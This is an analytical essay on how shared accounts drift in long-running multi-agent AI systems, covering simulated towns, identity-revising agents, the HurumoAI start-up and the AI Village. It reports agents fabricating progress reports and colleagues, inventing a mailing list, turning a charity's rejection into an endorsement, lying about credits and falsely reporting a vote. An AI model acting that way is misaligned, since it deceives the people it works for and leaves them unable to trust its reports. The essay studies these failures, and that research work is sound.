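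Asking readers wouldn't settle the matter alone, because they miss so many errors. In a test of the *Lost in Stories* checker, two professional web novelists read 200 stories containing 1,000 planted errors and found 17.1 per cent of them, while the automatic checker found 55 per cent. The novelists finished in two days and were paid a dollar a story, so they probably read quickly. Ordinary readers may also read quickly, but if they miss a contradiction, that doesn't mean they want it in the story.

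NSTAgent's list of promises suggests a fairer test. A checker could record the attendant's disappearance as an open question and count it as an error only if the story ended without explaining it. The run would have to continue past the apparent conflict, and the checker would have to judge whether a later explanation fitted the earlier scenes or was just an excuse for the conflict.

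## Simulated towns that run for days

Agents in a simulated town share a place and a history, and they keep their memories from one day to the next. The best-known early example is Smallville, which Park and colleagues built at Stanford for *Generative Agents* (2023). Its residents stored observations, rated their importance and periodically reflected on them. In one scene that Dazed retold, Eddy Lin told his father, John, about a piece of music he was writing for class, and John later told his wife, Mei.

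### Five towns with the same rules

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five copies of one town for 15 days each. Every copy started with ten agents with the same names, roles, rules and resources, and only the underlying models differed. In four towns, all ten agents ran on one model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini. The fifth town had two agents each on Claude and GPT-5-mini, and three each on Grok and Gemini. The researchers used these models instead of the companies' flagships to save money.

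The town has more than 40 locations and 120 tools, and many tools work only in certain places. For example, an agent has to be in the town hall to vote on a law. Agents constantly lose energy and die if they run out, and recharging costs credits. They start with three credits and can earn more by presenting their achievements to the other agents, who vote on which of them deserves a grant. A proposal that wins 70 per cent approval can change the constitution, add a resident or remove one.

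Each agent has three kinds of persistent memory. The first is a timestamped record of events, actions and dialogue, which the software keeps and the agent can search. The second is a diary in which the agent sums up its experiences. The third describes its relationship with every other agent, including the level of trust and recent dealings. Each agent also has a "soul", a short list of core convictions that it can add to or delete from.

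The system prompt tells agents to "evolve", and the constitution lets them rename or redefine themselves. An agent that openly takes on a new identity is following the town's rules, so the change doesn't by itself count as drift.

### How each town turned out

In the table, crimes are mainly punches, thefts and arson.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes as a share of actions | Articles added to the constitution | Public posts |
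|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0% | 32 | 249 |
| Gemini | 10 | 5.3% | 12 | 281 |
| Mixed | 3 | 0.04–4.2%, depending on the model | 15 | 360 |
| Grok | 0 | 4.6% | 0 | 18 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4% | 0 | 12 |

The Claude agents passed twelve measures on their first day, including a tax on inaction. Over the whole run they cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98 per cent of them in favour. The voting procedure may partly explain this near-unanimity. A proposal passed automatically once six agents had joined its proposer, and proposals received an average of 5.7 votes, so agents that would have voted against one may often have been too late.

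In the Grok town, an agent called Blackbox punched another agent, Anchor, within hours of the start, and Anchor immediately punched back. About an hour later, Flora threatened Anchor and stole its credits. Five agents had committed violations by the end of the first day, and all ten were dead within four days. A high crime rate doesn't always destroy a town, though. The Gemini agents committed crimes at a nearly steady pace for the full 15 days, and all of them survived.

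The GPT-5-mini agents committed few crimes and cast no votes. Emergence AI, which ran the experiment, reports in *Emergence World* that they failed to take the actions they needed to survive and died within seven days.

In the mixed town, crimes rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behaviour had reached saturation or that the agents had developed some restraint. A simpler explanation is that fewer agents were left to commit crimes, since according to the company, the levelling-off came when seven of the ten had died.

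The researchers gave each of the five towns a different label (stability, collapse, shared hallucination, dysfunction and complexity), which doesn't support their claim that the outcomes cluster around a small number of attractors. The towns also had identical starting conditions, so the experiment can't show that different starting points lead to the same outcome. The labels are loose. By the researchers' own criteria, dysfunction requires an intact population, yet they applied it to the GPT-5-mini town, which had no survivors.

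### The same models in mixed company

Some models behaved differently when they shared a town with other models. Crimes made up 4.6 per cent of Grok agents' actions in a town of their own but 0.4 per cent in the mixed town. The rate for Gemini agents fell from 5.3 to 4.2 per cent, while GPT-5-mini's rose from 0.4 to 0.5 per cent and Claude's from zero to 0.04 per cent. Akkil and colleagues call this "normative drift", meaning that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of the population around it. If they are right, agents influence each other in whole towns as they do in debates.

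Grok changed the most, but it didn't play the same roles in both towns. In the mixed town, it ran only the scientist, the capability architect and the intelligence specialist. Gemini ran the conflict mediator, whose instructions recommend "physical confrontations", and the resource strategist. In the all-Grok town, the agents in those two roles, Anchor and Flora, took part in the first fights. The all-Grok figure also comes from only four days in a collapsing town. Comparing the same three roles over the same days would be fairer.

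Crime in the mixed town was also spread very unevenly among the agents. Flora and Mira, both running on Gemini, committed 216 of the 237 crimes. Anchor, the third Gemini agent, committed only three despite instructions to provoke conflict. Neither the model nor an aggressive role can explain that difference by itself.

The evidence for Claude consists of one episode. On day 10, after Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice, Kade threatened Flora and twice stole Flora's credits. Kade had committed no crimes in 1,826 actions in the all-Claude town, but nobody there had burned down its home. The company suggests that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers, but retaliation doesn't require a learned norm, and Kade might have reacted in the same way to an arsonist running on Claude. Researchers could test this by having a scripted agent burn down a home in an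 otherwise all-Claude town, since the platform can stage attacks and other shocks.

### What crime and survival leave out

Crime rates and survival measure what the agents did. They are weak evidence about the accuracy of the agents' shared account, because a town can survive or die out whether or not its residents agree on things that never happened.

The Gemini town may be an example of the second case. Akkil and colleagues labelled it "shared hallucination" because its agents kept up elaborate stories with no basis in the town's recorded state. This was an overall judgment, and they gave no count of false claims at different times, so we can't tell when the stories departed from the record or how far. AI Village's *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* describes a similar habit in a separate group of long-running agents, where Gemini 2.5 Pro complained that its environment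 was "uniquely and quantifiably more hostile" than its peers'.

An audit of deception comes closest to checking the account. An LLM judge reviewed all 70,489 actions in the five towns, and the researchers compared the deceptions it flagged with the records of credits, votes and actions. In the most common confirmed deception, an agent asked for help by claiming to have no credits when it had some. There were 18 such cases in the Claude town, 7 in the mixed town, 4 in the Grok town and 3 in the Gemini town. The Claude town therefore had the most confirmed deception despite having no crimes, although the count treats one false plea sent to five agents as five cases.

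A false plea changes the shared account only if other agents believe it and build on it, so it is not narrative drift in itself. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, because the prompt showed each agent its own balance. The Claude agents also ran two experiments in which they agreed to spread a false claim and measure the reaction. The researchers counted the 11 resulting accusations separately because the agents had declared what they were doing.

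Only 12 of the judge's 28 accusations in the mixed town were confirmed. In several of the others, the judge had mistaken a true report of theft or arson for a fabrication. Another 17 accusations, from the mixed and Gemini towns, had no matching record to check. They concerned claims such as an agent saying it had rewritten the credit ledger, which no tool in the town allows. It makes sense to leave these claims out of a count of proven lies, but they would be among the most important statements to follow in a study of the shared account, because other agents could still have believed them.

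### The resident who never arrived

The mixed population provides the clearest example of a changing story about the town itself. As agents died, the others proposed a new resident, Lux v1.07, with the title "Metabolic Auditor". The town hall marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The survivors spent several days preparing for Lux's arrival. They adopted a welcome protocol, and Kade and Lovely published a letter to Lux with the line "Your Arrival Changes Everything". According to the letter, a fourth member would help the group reach reliable decisions even if one member was faulty. A tool named after Lux entered the town's registry, and agents used it three times.

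The agents had reason to expect Lux because the official record listed the proposal as successful. The administrator that kept this record was a language model, but not one of the residents. The first error therefore came from outside the residents' conversation, and planning a welcome based on it wasn't drift. Treating Lux as an existing resident would have been drift, since every agent's prompt contained a current list of residents. Akkil and colleagues describe the preparations as a serious attempt to rebuild the population, but elsewhere they list Lux among the mixed town's fabrications. A timeline of which agents expected Lux and which wrote as if it were present would distinguish the reasonable planning from the drift.

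Other statements contradicted the town's laws. Flora announced that "Article 15 is ACTIVE" although the proposal had failed. Thirty-seven hours after another proposal was rejected, an agent that had voted on it claimed it had passed. The audit counts these statements as deception and misinformation, but it checks statements individually and doesn't trace how other agents responded. If other agents had started to obey Article 15, the town's account of its laws would have drifted, whether Flora had lied or misremembered.

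Some agents worked to preserve the town's history. Lovely, a Claude agent with the role of community anchor, built a monument with five columns for residents who had died. On day 12 it also published an analysis of 2,110 logged actions, which cited four earlier papers by residents and made four predictions to be scored later. Public records like these can give later conversations a fixed reference, but they can also make a mistake seem authoritative. The researchers did not adopt the figures in Lovely's analysis.

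In the most widely reported story, the agent Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal from the town, according to Emergence AI. In its diary, Mira called this "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". The blogger reamby, in *The World that deleted itself*, interprets the vote as a judgment that staying was no longer worthwhile. The diary contains Mira's explanation, but it can't establish what caused the vote or whether Mira's account of itself had drifted.

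### A designed town and an interested company

Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration "several times" but don't say how many, and they report figures from only one representative run per town. They say the overall pattern was consistent across runs but the numbers varied. They don't give the range, so readers can't tell whether three survivors was typical for the mixed town. They make no statistical claims and present their observations as illustrations of what the platform can reveal.

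The town's design also encouraged some of the behaviour that made headlines. Agents had to keep up their "influence", and the prompt listed punching and intimidation among the ways to do so, though it also described physical violence as criminal. The arson tool's description restricted its use to agents whose character was "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". Blackbox's role was to trade, expose or weaponise information. Mira's role was to run social experiments, and it was told in its prompt that there were secrets to discover in Emergence World "and beyond", although the company says it did not explicitly program Mira's experiments on human operators.

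All the towns had this design, so it can't explain the differences between them, but it limits what can be inferred from those differences about the models in other settings. reamby makes a related point about words such as "collapse", which depend on a particular idea of a working society. An agent that helped others without proposing a law would add nothing to the count of new articles.

Fortune (2026) describes Emergence AI as an enterprise AI startup, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The company concludes from the experiment that autonomous systems need formally verified safety architectures, meaning software limits that developers can prove will hold. The experiment didn't compare towns with and without such limits.

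The published counts are also inconsistent. The company's account gives 352 crimes for the mixed town, while the paper gives 237. The paper attributes 28 acts of arson to Flora in one place and 56 in another, which makes it harder to check the agents' stories. On day 10, Kade confronted Flora and accused it of burning 27 buildings, which is close to the lower total but about half the higher one.

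### MicroVerse: a fixed self and an editable one

*MicroVerse* (2026), by a team led by Xiaomin Li and Yuexing Hao, directly measures changes in how agents describe themselves. Its 25 agents all run on Claude Haiku 4.5 and live in a desert without enough water for everyone. In each time step, or tick, an agent takes one action, such as moving, talking, trading or attacking. To stay alive, an agent uses one unit of water per tick in the control condition, two under mild scarcity and three under acute scarcity. An agent that runs out of water dies permanently.

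Each agent begins with a "soul file" that contains its backstory, core values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. The personas range from deeply helpful to ruthless. Veyra, a medic, will not refuse aid to the dying. Skarn, a raider, despises mercy but will not torture anyone. Mire starts with no moral boundaries at all, so the researchers can see whether it acquires any.

The agent also has a current identity, which starts as a copy of the soul file. The agent can rewrite this copy but not the original. Both appear in its prompt at every tick, so losing the original description can't explain a change.

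A revision usually follows a period of reflection. When an agent records a memory, it rates the importance from 1 to 10. Once the accumulation of important memories reaches a set threshold, the software shows the agent a selection of them with both versions of its identity. The agent then answers whether these experiences have changed who it is. The prompt includes a note that most reflections change nothing.

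The researchers call the resulting changes identity drift. Under the definition of narrative drift, if an agent openly revises its identity and gives its reasons, the change is closer to an acknowledged decision. However, those reasons come from memories that the agent wrote itself. If it rewrote its identity because of a betrayal that never happened, the change would count as drift. The software logs every action, and the team plans to check the agents' memories against this log as one of its tests.

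### Telling a new boundary from a reworded one

To score a revision, *MicroVerse* compares the old list of moral boundaries with the new one. A simple comparison would record any rewording as one boundary lost and another gained. The software therefore treats two lines as versions of the same boundary if they pass two tests. The first is Jaccard similarity,

J = (number of different words in both lines) / (number of different words in either line),

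which has to be at least 0.8. The second measures how similar the lines are as sequences, and has to be at least 0.85.

Dross, a ruthless persona, starts with the boundary "I will not kill someone who is no threat to me", which has 11 different words. Changing "kill" to "kill or harm" adds two words, so J is 11/13, or about 0.85. The sequence similarity is above 0.9, and the software records one modified boundary. By contrast, J is only 7/10 for the boundaries "I will not betray someone who trusted me" and "I will not lie to someone who trusted me". The software counts them as separate even though their sequence similarity is 0.90.

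The rule still misses paraphrases that use different words. It can also treat a reversal as a small edit. If Dross deleted the word "not", ten of the 11 words would remain and J would be 0.91, so the software would record a modified boundary even though its meaning had reversed. The count also weights minor additions and major changes equally. The text of each revision is therefore more informative than the totals.

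Recording an agent's identity only when the agent revised it would leave out agents that died early or never changed. In the later of its two studies, *MicroVerse* saved every living agent's identity every five ticks, plus a final version for all agents, living or dead.

### Boundaries against self-deception

The first study was a pilot with three runs for each level of scarcity. Agents added 111 boundaries, and the largest category, with 27 (24 per cent), was about not deceiving themselves. The researchers call this result unprompted because the prompts never mention self-deception.

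Hale shows how such a change can develop. Its soul file describes a water trader that profits from fear and is "constitutionally allergic to charity". Hale died before any reflection in six of the nine pilot runs, but in one run it lived long enough to revise its identity five times. It started writing that it had broken its boundaries through "reorganization" rather than by clear choice, and it coined the term "search-theater" for pretending to search without doing so effectively. By the end, its personality description included "capable of self-deception". Hale completed no trades in this run, so a successful deal can't have prompted the change.

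The prompts may still have encouraged this kind of writing. Each agent sees an old self next to a current one and has to say whether experience has changed it, which invites a story of personal growth. The model may matter too, since Claude Haiku 4.5 also tended to comment on its own conversations in self-play and in debates. Agents running on a less introspective model might add boundaries about water or trade instead. The researchers have not yet tested whether a new boundary predicts later behaviour, so the revisions do not show that the agents became more honest with themselves.

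In one set of pilot runs, nine agents revised their identities in the control condition, compared with four under mild scarcity and four under acute scarcity. Three agents survived the control run and none survived the other two, so some agents under scarcity may have died before they could revise anything. A fairer comparison would count revisions per tick that agents were alive.

In the same runs, raw counts of boundaries could overstate a turn towards kindness. The ruthless agents in the control condition had a net gain of nine boundaries, but after the researchers merged close paraphrases and classified the rest, the net gain in boundaries that protected others was one. Mire added five boundaries, only one of which concerned other agents.

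### How much the reflection threshold matters

The second study varied the threshold for reflection. A lower threshold gives an agent more chances to rewrite its identity, so an apparent tendency to drift could come partly from this setting. The team ran the town once at each of three thresholds. Each run had 25 agents and lasted 40 ticks.

| Threshold | Agents that revised their identity | Average tick of first revision | Net change in ruthless agents' boundaries protecting others |
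|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 18.6 | +2 |
| 80 | 2 | 27.0 | +2 |
| 150 | 1 | 35.0 | 0 |

Raising the threshold made revisions rarer and later. Some revisions may only have been delayed, because at a threshold of 150 the first one came five ticks before the run ended. A run of 300 ticks, the maximum in the pilot, would show whether the other agents eventually made revisions too.

The paper's abstract describes the system as "threshold-robust" and reports that lower thresholds preserve the direction of drift. The results section is rightly more cautious. Only 8 of the 75 agent histories contained a revision, and the highest threshold produced no change in boundaries protecting others, so there was no direction to compare. The study shows that the threshold affects how often and how soon agents revise themselves, but it doesn't establish whether the threshold affects what they write.

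The abstract calls all the results "preliminary existence proofs", meaning they show that such changes can occur but not how common they are. The experiments used one model and the same 25 invented personas. Agents in a town affect each other, so 25 agents don't provide 25 independent results. The categories came from keyword rules and one person's corrections, and nobody else checked them. No town had agents without assigned personas, so the experiments don't show what Claude Haiku 4.5 would write about itself in a desert if it had no character to play.

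*MicroVerse* measures each agent's account of itself separately, so it can't yet show whether changes pass from one agent to another. The team plans to test this by comparing the spread of new boundaries with the record of who talked to whom.

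## Invented facts that become shared memory

Some agents, like the residents of the simulated towns, have persistent memory. If one of them makes something up, the software may store the invention alongside real events, and the agent can later repeat it as a memory. This happened at HurumoAI, a start-up that the journalist Evan Ratliff staffed with AI agents in 2025. In the AI Village, a public experiment by the non-profit Sage, inventions also spread from one agent to others.

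### A company staffed by agents

Ratliff founded HurumoAI in June 2025 and documented it in his podcast, *Shell Game*. Its staff included five agents that could make phone calls, send emails and post on Slack, a workplace chat service. Kyle was the chief executive, Megan ran marketing and sales, Ash was the chief technology officer, Jennifer handled hiring and Tyler was a sales associate. They helped build Sloth Surf, an app that browses the internet for people who are tempted to procrastinate.

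At first the agents remembered nothing between calls. StationLM's *Minimum Viable Company* (2025), a transcript of the first episode, shows that they invented facts anyway. Ten minutes after Ratliff created Megan, Megan described having worked in the technology industry for eight years. In a later call, Megan called the company "Datasink", although the founders had already settled on HurumoAI.

Ratliff then worked with Maty Bohacek, a Stanford student and AI researcher, to give each agent its own memory. Kyle's was a Google document recording everything that had happened to the agent, and by February 2026 it was about 300 pages long. Ratliff often switched models, so the inventions can't be attributed to any one model. By then he mostly used recent versions of Claude, such as Opus 4.5.

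### How Kyle got a Stanford degree

In an interview, Clearer Thinking's *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (2026), Ratliff describes how an invented fact became memory. He had given Kyle only a basic role as a start-up founder. When he asked about its background on the phone, Kyle said it had gone to Stanford and worked at two earlier start-ups. None of this was in its prompt. The answer went into the memory document, which Kyle consults in every conversation. When the question came up again, Kyle gave the same answer, and each repetition reinforced the story.

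The crucial step was how the document recorded the call. A note that Kyle had claimed a Stanford degree would have been accurate, but Ratliff recalls the document reading "I went to Stanford". *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a framework for evaluating dialogue summaries, uses the term "viewpoint distortion" for the error of presenting a speaker's statement as fact. From then on, Kyle could repeat the false claim just by recalling its memory correctly.

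Outsiders can add false memories in the same way. Ratliff found that if a stranger mentioned a trip they had supposedly taken with Kyle, Kyle would agree and add details, such as where they had eaten. The conversation then became part of Kyle's memory.

Repetition alone doesn't prove that a claim came from memory. Megan said in its first call that it had spent a couple of years in growth marketing, and said so again later on a podcast it hosted with Kyle. The second mention could have come from a stored transcript, or the model could have produced the same generic career history twice.

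Ratliff didn't mind the agents inventing their own backstories, since he had left those details open. Filling in an open role isn't drift in itself. Claims about the company's work are different, because they can be checked against what the agents did.

### The 40 per cent improvement

The agents did nothing without a trigger, such as an email or a message, so Ratliff set up calendar invitations that prompted them to act and to check in with each other. One day Ash phoned him with an update on Sloth Surf. According to StationLM's *The Startup Chronicles* (2025), a transcript of the fourth episode, Ash said that user testing had ended the previous Friday, that a colleague called Alex had improved mobile performance by about 40 per cent in one day, and that marketing materials from Sarah were ready for review. There had been no user testing, and Alex and Sarah didn't exist.

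The message that prompted the call had asked for a progress summary, which may have encouraged Ash to invent progress. Bohacek's more general explanation is that developers fine-tune models on human ratings, and people tend to prefer answers that sound helpful to admissions of ignorance. He says this makes fabrication significantly more likely, but gives no figures.

When Ratliff objected, Ash apologised and admitted that it had no current information, so the call contained both the invention and its correction. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents*, reports that the agents' fabrications became permanent in their memories and that the agents later recalled them as true. If Ash's memory kept the 40 per cent figure without the correction, or a later search found only the figure, Ash could report it again as true.

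Ratliff had told the agents to state only facts in their memories, but they kept making things up. Even if they had obeyed, this would have solved only part of the problem, because Kyle's invented degree was in its memory.

Rock-Torcivia reports that Kyle also claimed the company had raised a seven-figure investment. Just under a year after the company began, Ratliff said in the Scientific American interview *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up* that it had raised no money. A false funding claim could do more damage than a false claim about a degree if other agents used it to plan spending.

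### Ratliff's 10 per cent

In the same interview, Ratliff says that "like, 10 percent" of what the agents told him was completely made up. This is a journalist's impression. He didn't count true and false statements, and the interview was partly comic. Rock-Torcivia quotes the remark without "like", so a human retelling lost a hedge, much as the chains of models did.

The rate of invention probably depended on the question. Ratliff says in the podcast that when he asked the agents what they had been doing, they would "inevitably" invent something. They were more reliable at structured tasks such as sorting job applications. The rate in progress reports, which a manager most needs to trust, could therefore be much higher than the average across everything the agents told him.

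### A joke about a company offsite

An account can also change quickly without long-term memory. Ratliff once joked about a "company offsite". According to Rock-Torcivia, the agents exchanged more than 150 messages about venues and dates in two hours, using $30 of computing credit before Ratliff shut them down. In a clip in the first episode, an agent observes that Ratliff had asked everyone to stop discussing the offsite, but that the team seemed excited about the hiking plans.

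At first, the agents may have taken their boss's joke as a proposal. But each message triggered replies from the other agents, who treated the trip as a real plan every time. Ratliff told Clearer Thinking that such exchanges could continue until the platform ran out of credits. He later limited how many times an agent could reply in some conversations, which stops the excess messages but doesn't correct the agents' mistake about the trip.

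### The list of 93 people

The best-documented invented facts at HurumoAI are mostly things one agent told Ratliff. The AI Village provides clearer evidence of agents adopting a fact that another agent invented. Each agent there has its own computer, internet access and a memory that it writes and organises itself, and the agents share a group chat. In May and June 2025, they tried to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in San Francisco.

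AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, Sage's own account, traces the central invention, a mailing list of 93 people, to OpenAI's o3. The agent had already made up a budget and started using it to look for a venue. It then mentioned the list, which nobody had compiled, and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, and made an empty one with "Mailing-List-Export-93" in its name.

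All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contacts, even though people repeatedly told them that the list had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the helpdesk. Sonnet's version also had three venues. By this point the list was part of the agents' shared account of events, and their work depended on it.

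The empty file may have made the invention more convincing, because it looked like the remains of a real export. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a timeline summarised by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that may contain errors, adds that o3 reported SHA-256 hashes for files that weren't there. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, so quoting one implies that the file exists. The page also reproduces a message from an organiser who thought one agent had hallucinated some supposedly lost sign-ups and all the agents had then recorded them in memory.

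Another of o3's inventions did not spread. After a public vote on whether it should remain leader, o3 reported a result in its own favour without checking. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* recounts that Sonnet 3.7 looked up the votes and found 9 of 13 were against o3, which then gave up the position. The agents could check o3's claim against a definite number. A failed search for the mailing list was less decisive, because they could take it to mean the file was lost.

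### A rejection that became an endorsement

In a later project, the Village agents tried to reduce global poverty. Claude Opus 4.1 built a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and several agents emailed charities about it. Heifer International sent separate rejections to Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, which Sonnet called "social proof".

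The claim then grew over tens of emails. Sonnet wrote to another charity that Heifer had tested the tool's loading speed, though o3 had run that test. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool. Opus 4.1 eventually described the tool as validated by Heifer and "deploying globally", although Opus had received a rejection of its own.

Opus's notes contained both the rejection and Sonnet's claim of social proof, and the software included those notes in every prompt. Opus therefore had the correct information available when it used the more flattering version, which also suited the purpose of a promotional email. AI Village calls this "doublethink", which implies that the agent held two contradictory beliefs, but the notes don't show what, if anything, Opus believed.

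Agents running on related models can invent similar false claims separately. Claude Sonnet 3.7 came up with roughly the same story about Heifer as Haiku did, and AI Village describes it as doing so independently. When the Claude agents later promoted a puzzle game, they invented users and testimonials without a misleading message from Sonnet 4.5 to prompt them, and most began doing so after about five to ten emails. Researchers studying how inventions spread therefore have to trace which agents read which messages.

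Some false memories begin as openly fictional details. When o3 lacked information for a task, it often filled in a plausible placeholder, such as an account name. Sage suspected that o3 forgot these were made up as it compressed its memory. In a comparison of models in the Village, only o3 had this habit.

### Sorting the errors

In *Conversational Hallucination Drift* (2026), Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya divide memory failures into commission, omission, distortion and confabulation. They tested a memory system built on Qwen3-32B with 500 questions about past conversations, and it answered 24.9 per cent correctly. Three annotators classified the results with very high agreement (kappa = 0.91).

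The abstract describes omission as the model honestly signalling that it failed to retrieve the answer. Confabulation can occur even when the correct answer is in the context. Here, commission can mean asserting something that never happened, and distortion can mean misreporting something that did. The table uses these interpretations.

| Error | Example | Record that would help to identify it |
|---|---|---|
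| Commission | o3 refers to a list of 93 contacts | A history of files and sign-ups, with no such list |
| Omission | Ash admits it has no current information on Sloth Surf | A history of work on the app |
| Distortion | Sonnet 4.5 presents Heifer's rejection as validation | The original email |
| Confabulation | Opus 4.1 claims worldwide deployment | The email and a copy of Opus's prompt |

The categories overlap, since Sonnet 4.5 had also read its rejection before describing it as validation. Ash's 40 per cent figure is also hard to classify. Ratliff says the correct information was in Ash's memory, but it's unclear whether it reached the model during the call. If it did, the report was a confabulation, and a better search wouldn't have prevented it.

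The taxonomy also can't fully describe Kyle's invented degree. Once the degree was in memory, Kyle retrieved it correctly every time, so an auditor would have to check where the memory came from to find the error.

### What a separate log would detect

An auditor can answer that question with a log of real events if the software writes the log and the agents can't edit it. Each entry would give the time, the agent, the action and its result, such as an email sent, a file created or a test completed. The auditor could look for the event behind each claim in an agent's memory. For Ash's report, the log would contain no test sessions, no change to the app's code and no colleague called Alex.

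HurumoAI's agents already had long, chronological memories, but these mixed what the agents had done with what they had said. A log that includes conversations should therefore record "Ash reported a 40 per cent improvement" separately from any measurement of performance. Otherwise it would present claims as facts, as Kyle's document did.

Recording who did what would also catch cases where an agent mistakes another agent's experience for its own. *The Best Lack All Conviction*, an observer's post about the AI Village, describes Claude Sonnet 4.5 announcing that it had received a philosophical question on its blog, "as I mentioned earlier". Claude Opus 4.5 had mentioned the question 12 minutes before, and it was on Opus's blog. Sonnet noticed the mistake when it couldn't find the comment on its own blog.

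A complete log could also show whether a missing file was lost or never existed. For the 93-person list, the log would start with o3's reference to it, followed by Sonnet creating an empty file, with no earlier entry showing anyone collecting addresses. Records can also reveal real things the agents have missed. Two days before the San Francisco event, the agents knew of no confirmed guests until Opus 4 opened the actual sign-up form and found eight.

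*Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) gives experimental evidence for keeping the original source. It tested models on details such as bookings and departure times from MultiWOZ, a standard collection of task-oriented dialogues. A memory that had lost information could be worse than an empty one, because a model might reuse a wrong value from it. Claude Opus expressed uncertainty in its text but still gave the wrong value half the time. Going back to the source helped, but the test guaranteed that the source was present and identifiable. In a company with months of calls and emails, finding the right entry would be harder.

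No company's log can confirm every claim. A log could show that Kyle was the first to mention Stanford, but it couldn't verify a human colleague's degree. Even if it contained Heifer's email, it wouldn't show what Heifer did with the tool afterwards. Logs can also be wrong, like the town hall's record of a new resident in Emergence World.

Detecting an invented fact doesn't guarantee that it gets corrected either. Kyle once phoned a job candidate on a Sunday night, then told her by email that the caller had been someone else. If Kyle or the software had checked a phone record before the email went out, it would have exposed the false denial. Opus 4.1 had Heifer's rejection in its prompt and still wrote the opposite, so giving agents access to a log may not be enough. A separate check could hold back any message that reports a completed action until it finds a matching event.

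## Whether drift keeps growing or levels off

A conversation should become less reliable the longer it runs if each change to the shared account makes the next one more likely. But if something keeps pulling the agents back, the account may move a certain distance from its reference and stay there. Rath describes a decline that speeds up, while Dongre and colleagues describe a divergence that levels off.

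### A simulated decline

Rath proposes an Agent Stability Index for teams of agents that do office work. It combines twelve measures in four groups, each on a scale where 1 means perfect stability:

ASI = 0.30C + 0.25T + 0.25I + 0.20B.

C averages three measures of consistency: how consistent the agents' answers are, how consistent their reasoning steps are, and how well their confidence matches their accuracy. T covers which tools they use, in what order and with what settings. I covers how often agents agree, how many messages a handover takes and whether agents keep to their specialities. B covers the length of replies, new kinds of error and how often a person has to step in. If the four averages are 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, the index is 0.79.

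An average like this can hide a serious failure. If the measure of role-keeping fell to 0 and the other eleven stayed at 1, the index would still be 0.92. Rath treats drift as detectable below 0.85, so agents could abandon their specialities completely without reaching that threshold.

In Rath's results, the index fell below 0.85 after a median of 73 interactions. The decline sped up from 0.08 points per 50 interactions over the first 100 interactions to 0.19 points per 50 between interactions 300 and 400. Rath attributes the acceleration to feedback, in which one needlessly long reply, for example, sets a precedent for the next.

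All these figures come from Rath's simulation, not from observations of running agents. Rath modelled 847 workflows and gave the simulated agents characteristics attributed to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The simulation's parameters are available only on request, so a reader of the paper can't tell whether the acceleration resulted from simpler assumptions or was itself assumed. It is easy to forget that the data are simulated, because the paper's limitations section refers to data from financial services and observation windows of 18 months. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) credits Rath with having "documented" a 42 per cent fall in task success, even though it mentions the simulation.

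The simulated figures also conflict with each other. The two rates of decline imply a loss of 0.54 points by interaction 400, excluding the 200 interactions between the two periods. But the index is a weighted average of four groups, and none of them lost more than 46 per cent by interaction 500. Half the workflows had ended by interaction 127, so the faster decline also depends on the minority that ran much longer. Rath leaves open whether real systems would eventually stabilise.

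### Measured errors that build up

Experiments with actual models provide better evidence of compounding. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. On every turn, the researchers named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total.

If a model gets each step right with a constant probability p, its chance of getting t steps right in a row is p^t. With p = 0.99, that chance falls to a half after about 69 steps, so errors can accumulate even though the model's error rate never changes.

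In the experiment, however, accuracy on individual turns fell too. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, they were less accurate than at the start, so length also reduced accuracy. Larger models were no less affected by earlier errors, but models that reasoned before answering were not affected.

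*Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (2026) tested four open-weight models on problems that required them to keep commitments from earlier turns. After structured feedback, the models rarely contradicted themselves, but they still forgot commitments, and this forgetting compounded as conversations got longer.

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how far documents moved from a fixed original. They had 19 models make an edit and then reverse it, for example by splitting an accounting ledger into separate files and merging them again. A perfect model would restore the original every time. The table shows how similar the documents were to the originals, on a scale from 0 to 100.

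| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The damage kept growing but at a slower rate, whereas Rath reported acceleration. GPT-5.4 lost 20.6 points over the first ten edits and 7.9 over the next ten. The smaller amount of remaining content doesn't fully explain the slowdown, because the later loss was only 10 per cent of what remained. The most fragile content may have been lost first, and later edits often repeated earlier ones. Each edit took place in a new session, so the design resembles a transmission chain more than a conversation.

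### A divergence that settles

Dongre and colleagues measure something different. At every turn, the model under test and GPT-4.1 receive the same history, and each assigns probabilities to the possible next words or pieces of words. The researchers then compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D_t = Σ q_t(y) log[q_t(y) / p_t(y)],

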